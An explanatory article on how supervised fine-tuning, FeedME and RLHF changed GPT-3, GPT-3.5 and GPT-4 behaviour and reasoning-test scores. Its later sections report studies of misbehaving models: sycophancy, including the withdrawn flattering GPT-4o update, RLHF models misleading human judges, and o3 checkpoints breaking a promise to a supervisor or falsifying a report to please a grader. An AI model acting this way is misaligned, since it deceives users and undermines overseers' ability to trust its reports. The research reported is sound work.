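# How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback change GPT models' behaviour on reasoning tests

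## How are GPT models trained, and which released models show each stage?

GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") is a family of language models from OpenAI. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and computing the probabilities again. OpenAI first trains a neural network to predict a very large amount of ordinary text, then trains it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This later training turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests.

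They also affect the model's performance on reasoning tests. A tuned model may solve more or fewer problems than the untuned one, and it may hedge more or become worse at judging its own accuracy. From GPT-3 in June 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI released models that had stopped at different stages of this training, so outside researchers could give the same test to models with and without a given stage. To interpret their results, readers need to know what happens at each stage and which models went through it.

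### Pre-training

Language models handle text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over a text of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on up to x_T, it tries to maximise

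$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the network gives the right token a probability of 0.25, that token contributes log 0.25, or about −1.39. Raising the probability to 0.5 improves the contribution to about −0.69. OpenAI used this procedure to train the largest GPT-3 model on text from the internet. The model has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI offered it to customers as davinci.

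A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Its training objective doesn't distinguish a request that should be answered from text that should be continued with more of the same, so it may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3 in French to write a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead wrote three more writing assignments in French, a plausible way to continue a web page of writing exercises.

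A base model's output depends heavily on small cues in the prompt. When Ye, Chen and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), the share of davinci's outputs that they could read as answers fell steeply on most of the datasets they tried. With the cue in place, davinci did well on several of the same kinds of task. A base model can therefore score low because it doesn't treat the prompt as a question, whether or not it could have worked out the answer.

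### Supervised fine-tuning

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a three-step method for training GPT-3 to follow instructions, and named the resulting model InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, supplied the human data. Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, and over 96% of the data was in English.

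Contractors classified 45.6% of customers' prompts as requests to generate text, another 11.2% as brainstorming, and 2.6% as questions about a supplied passage. They had no category for mathematics or logic, though a few of the illustrative prompts are questions of this kind (one asks for the derivative of the sine function). Any change this training made to a model's score on a mathematics test was largely a side effect.

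The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for which labelers wrote a good answer to each of about 13,000 prompts. They had written 11,295 of these prompts themselves, and 1,430 came from customers. OpenAI needed the labelers' prompts to get started, because few users sent instructions to a model that could not follow them. During SFT, the network still learns to predict the next token, but the text it predicts is now the labeler's answer.

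The median demonstration was 18 tokens long, about a sentence, for prompts written by contractors, and 39 tokens long for prompts from customers. These lengths leave little room for written step-by-step reasoning.

In this first step, OpenAI trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times over. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations outside its training set, which is usually a sign that a model has begun to memorise. But human raters still preferred the versions with more training, so OpenAI kept training and chose the final model by predicted human approval.

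### The reward model

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so the next step uses comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI sampled between four and nine answers from its models and had a labeler rank them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so there are many times more comparisons than prompts.

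From these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. It used a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters and replaced the final layer, which normally produces the token probabilities, with one that produces a score. Training minimises this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

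Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler preferred, y_l is the one the labeler ranked lower, and r_θ is the score that the reward model, with parameters θ, gives an answer. E is the average over D, the dataset of comparisons, and K is the number of answers ranked for a prompt. Dividing by the number of pairs those answers form keeps a prompt with nine answers from outweighing one with four. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other and large when the order is wrong.

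In an invented example, the prompt is "Pencils cost 2 dollars for three. What do 12 pencils cost?" and a labeler prefers the answer "8 dollars" to "24 dollars". If the reward model initially gives both answers a score of 0, the difference is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss on this pair is −log 0.5, about 0.69. Training then raises the score of "8 dollars" and lowers that of "24 dollars". If the scores reach 0.8 and −0.3, the difference is 1.1, σ(1.1) is about 0.75, and the loss falls to 0.29. If the labeler had preferred "24 dollars", the same scores would have given a loss of 1.39, and training would push them the other way. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other. Since e^1.1 is about 3, the reward model predicts that labelers would pick "8 dollars" about three times as often as "24 dollars".

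Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the labelers' demonstrations score 0 on average.

The reward model's score measures labelers' approval. If a labeler misses an arithmetic error and likes the tone of the wrong answer, the reward model learns to score that answer higher. OpenAI generally told labelers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which helps, but labelers also disagree with one another. They chose the same answer 72.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted labelers' choices about as well as one labeler's choice predicts another's, with 72.4% accuracy for the labelers they were trained on and 69.6% for new ones.

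### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the last step, the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This is the reinforcement learning in "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF). OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts, with no answers or ratings attached. In each episode, the training program draws a prompt, the language model writes a response, and the reward model scores it, with no human taking part. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes, or about eight responses per prompt.

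Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores to update the model. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. PPO makes a response's tokens more probable if the response earns more than the estimate, and less probable if it earns less. PPO is "proximal" because it limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved by about 20% from its value when the model wrote the response, moving it further in that direction does not improve PPO's training objective.

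The quantity that training tries to maximise has three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{objective}(\phi) ={}& E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] \\ &+ \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]\end{aligned}$$

In reinforcement learning, a "policy", π, is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, with parameters φ. The term r_θ(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and it makes the model more likely to give answers that labelers would probably like.

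The term with β penalises the model for moving away from the SFT model. It grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the model in training and its probability under the SFT model. Averaged over the responses of the model in training, this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The reward model is reliable only on answers like the ranked ones it was trained on, so without the penalty PPO could train the model to produce strange text that happens to score well.

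OpenAI set β to 0.02, which is a light touch. If the new model makes a response 148 times as likely as the SFT model did, the logarithm of the ratio is about 5 and the penalty only 0.1, while the two pencil answers differ in reward by 1.1. One can also work out where the process would end if it ran to completion. With γ at zero, the probabilities that maximise the objective are

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

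and a reward difference of 1.1 would multiply the odds of "8 dollars" against "24 dollars" by e^55, a number with 24 digits. A finite training run need not come anywhere near that point. Still, the formula makes plain which way the pressure runs. Where the reward model sees a clear difference, the tuned model should end up giving nearly the same answer every time, even if the SFT model had spread its bets.

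The term with γ adds some pre-training back in: while the model trains on prompts, it also keeps learning to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, with γ set to 27.8. OpenAI added the term because PPO alone lowered scores on several public tests, a drop it called an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues call the version with this term PPO-ptx and the version without it PPO. In their paper, "InstructGPT" means PPO-ptx unless they say otherwise.

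The paper's PPO runs started from a different SFT model than the one whose results appear beside theirs. Their starting model had gone through the demonstrations twice instead of 16 times, with 10% pre-training data mixed in. Some of the gap between the "SFT" and "PPO" results may come from that difference.

These fine-tuning stages take far less compute than pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues report that pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. SFT on the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and PPO-ptx took 60, or 1.6% of the pre-training compute. The reward in this method comes only from predicted human preference. A later method uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking an answer.

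### FeedME and the released models

Not all the models offered to customers under the InstructGPT name were trained with the published method. OpenAI's blog post on InstructGPT described RLHF as the core technique, but a sidenote said that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different" method. Few readers noticed this. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, reports that its author spent months attributing the odd behaviour of one such model, text-davinci-002, to RLHF before learning that the model had not been trained with it.

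OpenAI calls the other method FeedME, which Ye and colleagues expand as "Feedback Made Easy". It is a form of SFT in which the model learns to imitate both demonstrations that people wrote and answers that earlier models wrote and labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. FeedME uses human judgement to select examples, without a reward model or PPO.

The model-written answers make FeedME harder to interpret than plain SFT. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, said they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few samples from base models. He did not specify how those earlier models had been trained. If some had been trained with RLHF, FeedME models may have learned to imitate their behaviour, and so could show effects of reinforcement learning without being trained that way themselves.

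The table below lists the models that matter most for the later comparisons. For the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, it follows the lineage reconstructed from OpenAI's model index by Ye and colleagues and by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *GPT-Fathom*.

| Model | Generation | Built on | Training at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | – | Pre-training only (base model) |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | davinci | FeedME |
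| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | – | Pre-training on text and program code (base model) |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF with PPO |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Tuning for chat |
| GPT-4 base | GPT-4 | – | Pre-training only (base model) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 base | Post-training that includes RLHF |

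The GPT-3.5 rows are the most useful because they follow one series of models from the base model through FeedME and PPO to chat, with no stage missing. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-001 provides a second test of FeedME, on a weaker base model. OpenAI never made GPT-4 base generally available, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI's own results. Each comparison assumes that neighbouring models differ only in the stage named, which OpenAI's documents do not establish.

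Text-davinci-002 had already been tuned through FeedME, on human demonstrations and highly rated model answers, though comparisons of later models sometimes treat it as the untuned starting point. Comparing it with text-davinci-003 can show what PPO added to a model that already followed instructions, but not what tuning as a whole did to a base model. The proper baseline for that is code-davinci-002, despite its name, which suggests a specialised programming tool. The similarly named davinci-002, which OpenAI released later, is a base model that replaced the original GPT-3 base models. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes such models as "not trained with instruction following".

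The name gpt-3.5-turbo covers several dated versions, which can perform differently. On a programming test, Zheng and colleagues measured a score of 53.9% for the March 2023 version and 80.0% for the June version. A result reported for "ChatGPT" without a date is therefore hard to match to a version.

These models are no longer current. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* notice gave January 4, 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci and the three text-davinci models, and *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an unofficial guide, lists gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 for shutdown on October 23, 2026. OpenAI's current models belong to the GPT-6 generation, and the newest flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra. The first model of that generation, GPT-6 Astra, is not a fine-tuned version of any earlier model, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's launch post,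 *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the model's system card reports alignment improvements at points ranging from choosing pre-training data to grading answers during reinforcement learning. In the InstructGPT recipe, by contrast, alignment work began only after pre-training.

### The tests and how researchers put the questions

Five tests come up repeatedly in comparisons of these models:

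- GSM8K has 8,500 word problems from grade-school mathematics, such as working out a shopping bill in several steps.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, in seven subject areas.
- BIG-Bench Hard gathers 23 difficult tasks, most of them calling for some reasoning, from a much larger collection called BIG-Bench.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions across many academic subjects, and leans more on knowledge than the other four do.
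- HumanEval asks for short Python programs and runs each one against a set of tests. Results usually appear as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works.

A score on any of them depends on how the researcher writes the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task. A few-shot prompt first gives some examples with their answers, so a five-shot prompt gives five. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the prompt either tells it to or includes examples that do so.

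Chain-of-thought prompting can affect scores more than the choice of model. Zheng and colleagues gave the first released version of GPT-4 eight examples from GSM8K. It solved 45.7% of the problems when the examples contained only final answers, and 92.1% when they also contained the reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised the base model code-davinci-002 from 18.3% to 60.2%, which is higher than GPT-4's score without it. On MMLU, where much of the difficulty is in knowing the facts, the same change lowered code-davinci-002's score from 68.3% to 62.8%.

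Researchers also have to decide what counts as an answer. One method for multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so even a model that cannot solve the problems will score about as well as random guessing. Zheng and colleagues instead let the model write freely and had a program search the text for the answer. This is closer to how people use these systems, but a base model that keeps writing without naming an option can score close to zero. They therefore included one example in most prompts, and found that this was enough for the stronger base models to pick up the format.

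Whether FeedME appears to improve or worsen a model's performance can depend on the number of examples in the prompt. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday scene. With no examples, code-davinci-002 scored 39.2% in Zheng and colleagues' runs, and text-davinci-002, the same model after FeedME, scored 53.3%. With ten examples, code-davinci-002 scored 73.4% and text-davinci-002 scored 66.4%.

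## Do the tuned models follow the user's intent better?

Tuned models follow the user's intent better. When OpenAI's labelers compared the largest GPT-3 model with the InstructGPT model of the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Tuned models more often attempt the given task and use the requested format, and this alone can raise a test score. But people also approve of some wrong answers, and training on their approval can make those answers more common.

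### How OpenAI compared the models

Ouyang and colleagues took their test prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The team of about 40 contract labelers who had written the demonstrations and ranked the answers also did most of the judging. They read each prompt, tried to infer what the user wanted, and judged the models' answers by that. For each model, the researchers counted how often labelers preferred its answer to one from the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose that model as the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the range. Labelers also rated every answer from 1 to 7 and noted specific faults, such as attempting the wrong task.

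GPT-3 often fails to treat a prompt as a request, which makes it a weak baseline. The researchers therefore also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, a fixed text placed before every prompt to show the model how to respond to instructions. To find a good prefix, two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out options on GPT-3 and submitted their best two. The team used the prefix that gave GPT-3's responses the highest score from the reward model.

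Labelers rated the PPO models highest, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with the prefix, and plain GPT-3. In direct comparisons between models with 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. The prefix improved GPT-3's results without changing the model itself, so a good part of InstructGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3 was that it worked well without a prefix.

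InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time, so reinforcement learning made the answers much better than fine-tuning on demonstrations alone had. The PPO runs started from a slightly different SFT model, but this probably explains little of the margin, because PPO's results hardly changed when the researchers varied the starting model. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with the prefix by a similar margin, which suggests that SFT was only modestly better than a well-chosen prompt.

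Even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat plain GPT-3, with 175 billion. It had presumably learned far less in pre-training, but it made better use of what it had learned. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 blog post that announced InstructGPT, describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but were hard to bring out by prompting. It argues that so little extra training could not have taught the model much that was new.

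Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they changed the prompts and the judges. The original prompts may have favoured InstructGPT because they came from people using an early version of it, who wrote instructions, while GPT-3's users had learned to write openings for the model to continue. With prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, the results were similar, although the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The original judges had also supplied the training data, so the model might have learned their particular tastes, but a separate group of labelers who had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

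Labelers also preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. They preferred it to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, which suggests that fine-tuning on just any instructions would not have worked as well. The FLAN and T0 models were each trained on about a million examples. InstructGPT's human data covered far fewer prompts, but those prompts were more like customers' requests. Classification and question answering, which dominate academic collections, made up only about 18% of those requests.

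Even with these checks, the labelers were not the users, so they had to guess the user's intent from the prompt alone, without knowing where the answer would appear or who would read it. Most comparisons were also judged by only one labeler, to limit costs.

### What changed at each stage

On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a passage, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. OpenAI's post gives a slightly lower figure for InstructGPT and adds one for the SFT model. The table's rows on invented content and on whether an answer would suit a customer assistant use the post's figures, which combine models of three sizes. The other rows are Ouyang and colleagues' results for the 175-billion-parameter models.

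| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| True answers on TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity score when told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity score when told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

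The SFT model invented the least. Training on demonstrations alone cut invented content by about four-fifths, but adding reinforcement learning more than doubled what remained. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, from the results of their toxicity test, that the SFT model sometimes wrote very short answers, which may have left less room for invention. Even in OpenAI's first results, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers overall, although the SFT model's were more faithful.

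On TruthfulQA, reinforcement learning helped much more. This test has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative, so almost all of its gain came from true but uninformative answers. Nearly all of InstructGPT's true answers were informative. The test includes many questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which would exaggerate any other model's advantage over it. On the remaining questions, though, the improvement was only a couple of percentage points smaller.

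The toxicity scores measure obedience without relying on anyone's preference. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, asked for either respectful or offensive completions, and scored the results with an automatic tool. Changing the instruction moved GPT-3's average score by 0.052, the SFT model's by 0.057 and InstructGPT's by 0.204. InstructGPT was a little more polite than GPT-3 when told to be polite and much more offensive when told to be offensive. Almost all of the added obedience on this test came with reinforcement learning, and that obedience also made the model more useful to people with bad intentions.

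OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar preference test comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, and sampled one answer from each model for each prompt. Labelers judged whether each answer was what the user would have wanted, without knowing which model had written it. They saw the answers in random order. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. But GPT-4 also has a stronger base model, so we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from better tuning.

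In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a 2026 study of conversational replies, people tended to prefer GPT-3.5's replies to those of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that scores higher on most benchmarks. The researchers examined 60 turns on which the two models' ratings differed and found that GPT-4o's replies tended to be wordier and less engaging, which may be why people liked them less.

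### Why obedience affects test scores

A reasoning test that lets the model write freely can only give credit for an answer that the scoring program can find. The score is therefore a product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{readable}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{readable})$$

Suppose two models are right 80% of the time when they give a readable answer. If the first gives a readable answer to 95% of the questions and the second to 50%, they score 76% and 40%. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the first model reasons almost twice as well as the second.

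When Ye and colleagues removed the cue "Answer" from their prompts but kept the questions the same, davinci produced far fewer readable outputs, and almost none on some datasets.

Worked examples can get davinci to answer in the expected format. On WSJ, a dataset for labelling the part of speech of every word in a sentence, davinci scored zero with no examples in the prompt but could do the task with three. Examples did not significantly improve its performance on tasks that depend more on inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These results are consistent with the idea that the examples mainly taught davinci what an answer should look like.

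Tuning does some of the same work. With no examples in the prompt, the GPT-3.5 base model, code-davinci-002, scored 22.9% on WSJ. Text-davinci-002, which had gone through FeedME, scored 70.3%, and text-davinci-003, which had also gone through PPO, scored 88.5%. It would be a mistake to read these numbers as growth in the models' knowledge of grammar. The task demands a label for every word in a fixed layout, so a model that knows the parts of speech but uses another layout can fail it. (Ye and colleagues tested the base models on only 100 samples per dataset, which makes their scores less precise, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.)

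Tuned models can fail in this way too. MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, so random guessing would be right half the time. Text-davinci-001, a FeedME model, averaged 21.6% over three wordings of the prompt, probably because many of its outputs did not count as either "yes" or "no". Its scores varied widely between wordings. With one worked example, it averaged 70.4%. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo also had trouble following the instructions for labelling parts of speech, although it had been through more stages of tuning than the models that did well.

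Scoring the probabilities of the listed options avoids unreadable answers, but it doesn't let the model write out its reasoning. If a tuned model does better only when it answers in free text, it may be better at following the answer format or at reasoning in writing. To tell which, a researcher has to report how many answers were unreadable as well as how many were wrong.

### When people prefer a wrong answer

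Following a request closely can lead to a bad answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The model offered several theories about the benefits before adding that no scientific evidence supported them. The researchers thought this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. A labeler can spot a false premise this obvious but might miss an error partway through a proof.

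*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested what happens when people can't easily check a model's answers. The researchers trained models with RLHF, then asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. On question answering, the judges' error rate rose after RLHF from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward model, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. The models' wrong answers had become more convincing, and judges more often marked them as correct with full confidence, although the models had not become better at the task. When the researchers used a more accurate reward, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. The problem therefore came mostly from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

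Models can also seek people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a mistake, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, including gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and models from Anthropic and Meta. In one experiment, the researchers asked a question and then replied to the answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but after the challenge it apologised and changed its answer to India. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

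The questions in this experiment included problems from MATH and MMLU, so a model may solve a reasoning problem and then abandon the solution because a user objects. Every assistant also became less accurate on factual questions when users suggested a wrong answer before it responded and added that they were not at all sure. The largest drop was 27%, for Meta's Llama 2, and GPT-4 was the least affected.

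These experiments show that assistants trained on human feedback are sycophantic, but not that the feedback causes it. Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in 15,000 human comparisons from one of Anthropic's datasets. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Its effect was small, though, because no single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about 6%, and people also favoured the more truthful answer.

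The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its Claude 2 assistant. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the scores of answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the sycophantic answers, which were the most persuasive of thousands of attempts. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, though for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

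Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so pre-training and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. This evidence about causes comes from Anthropic's data and models, and OpenAI's training may differ. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preferences and found that people's preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest preferences for agreement often occurred where the user was right. Human feedback seems to reward unwarranted agreement only in some situations and datasets.

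### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

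By then, OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined many reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the thumbs signal, so exactly how much that signal contributed is unknown.

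The InstructGPT labelers had to guess what users wanted. Asking users directly probably made the problem worse in this case, because a user may click thumbs-up on a pleasing answer that later turns out to be bad advice.

OpenAI's checks before release also missed the sycophancy. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and began adding sycophancy tests. A test like the one in which people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 might not have caught the problem, because users liked the sycophancy.

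### Reinforcement learning with an automatic grader

Flattery doesn't affect an automatic grader, such as a program that runs software tests, but a model can still learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even if its users or developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved at different points in training. These checkpoints came from reinforcement learning aimed at improving the model's capabilities, without safety training, rather than from ordinary RLHF on human preferences, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

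The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that required a certain editing tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

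With a checkpoint from early in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty broke it 24% of the time. With a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the later checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

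Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. To measure how far a checkpoint sided with the grader, they again compared two copies. Let p be the share of programs in a given style from the copy whose documents stated that the grader wants that style and another party, such as users, wants the opposite. Let q be the share from the copy whose documents stated the reverse. The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

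$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive result means the model sided with the grader. Applying the same formula to the promise-breaking rates gives about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

The tendency to side with the grader rose during training, on average across 14 programming tests, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. Results changed little when the conflict was between two of those others, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just become better at learning from the documents. The increase was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but smaller and less certain on two of the other tests that the researchers examined closely.

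Training on the documents also had the side effect of making both copies of the early checkpoint break their promises much less often than the original checkpoint did, perhaps because the documents mentioned honesty so often. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence than either copy's rate alone.

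## Does each training stage raise or lower accuracy?

No training stage raised or lowered accuracy on every test. In the GPT-3.5 series, FeedME lowered most scores, PPO raised most of them again, and chat tuning greatly raised mathematics scores but lowered scores on some other tests. GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF. Several of these differences shrink or reverse when researchers add examples to the prompt or score the answers differently, so some of the apparent changes in accuracy are changes in how the models write their answers.

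### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

OpenAI's first RLHF experiments lowered GPT-3's scores on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, two reading tests with questions about a passage. Some SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer in the passage, and DROP often requires counting, comparing or adding numbers. One DROP question, for example, requires finding the second-largest age group in a city from each group's share of the population. Ouyang and colleagues also found lower scores on HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. The table gives their results for the 175-billion-parameter models with examples in the prompt. It also includes RTE, in which the model judges whether a conclusion follows from a passage.

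| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The SQuAD and DROP scores are F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The translation score measures similarity to a reference translation, and the other two are percentages of correct answers.

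PPO without pre-training data caused most of the loss in accuracy. Its model scored 14 points below the SFT model on SQuAD and about 8 points below it on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, however, the SFT model scored lowest. PPO-ptx answered about 42 more of the 277 RTE questions correctly than GPT-3 did. RTE and DROP require more inference than the other tests in the table, and tuning raised accuracy on RTE but lowered it on DROP.

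OpenAI reduced the alignment tax with PPO-ptx, which mixes pre-training into PPO. Training used eight pieces of pre-training text for every scored response, which doubled the training time. With examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and about three-quarters of the loss on DROP and translation, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Labelers liked its answers about as much as those of the model trained with PPO alone.

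OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. Raising the penalty to 100 times its usual strength on the 1.3-billion-parameter model greatly reduced predicted approval, yet the SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, few of which resembled these tests, whereas pre-training text covers a much wider range of writing.

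Even with the mixture, too much training lowered accuracy again. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as many episodes as usual, it was ahead of GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP early in training but slightly behind by the end.

Some of the loss in accuracy also depended on the prompt. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the SFT model scored 15.8. With examples showing what an answer should look like, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3, but the PPO model was still more than 7 points behind.

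### GPT-3.5 stage by stage

None of those tests involved solving mathematics problems step by step. Zheng and colleagues compared the GPT-3.5 models on several tests that did. For BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K and MATH, the prompts contained examples with written reasoning. For HumanEval, each model got one attempt per problem and no examples.

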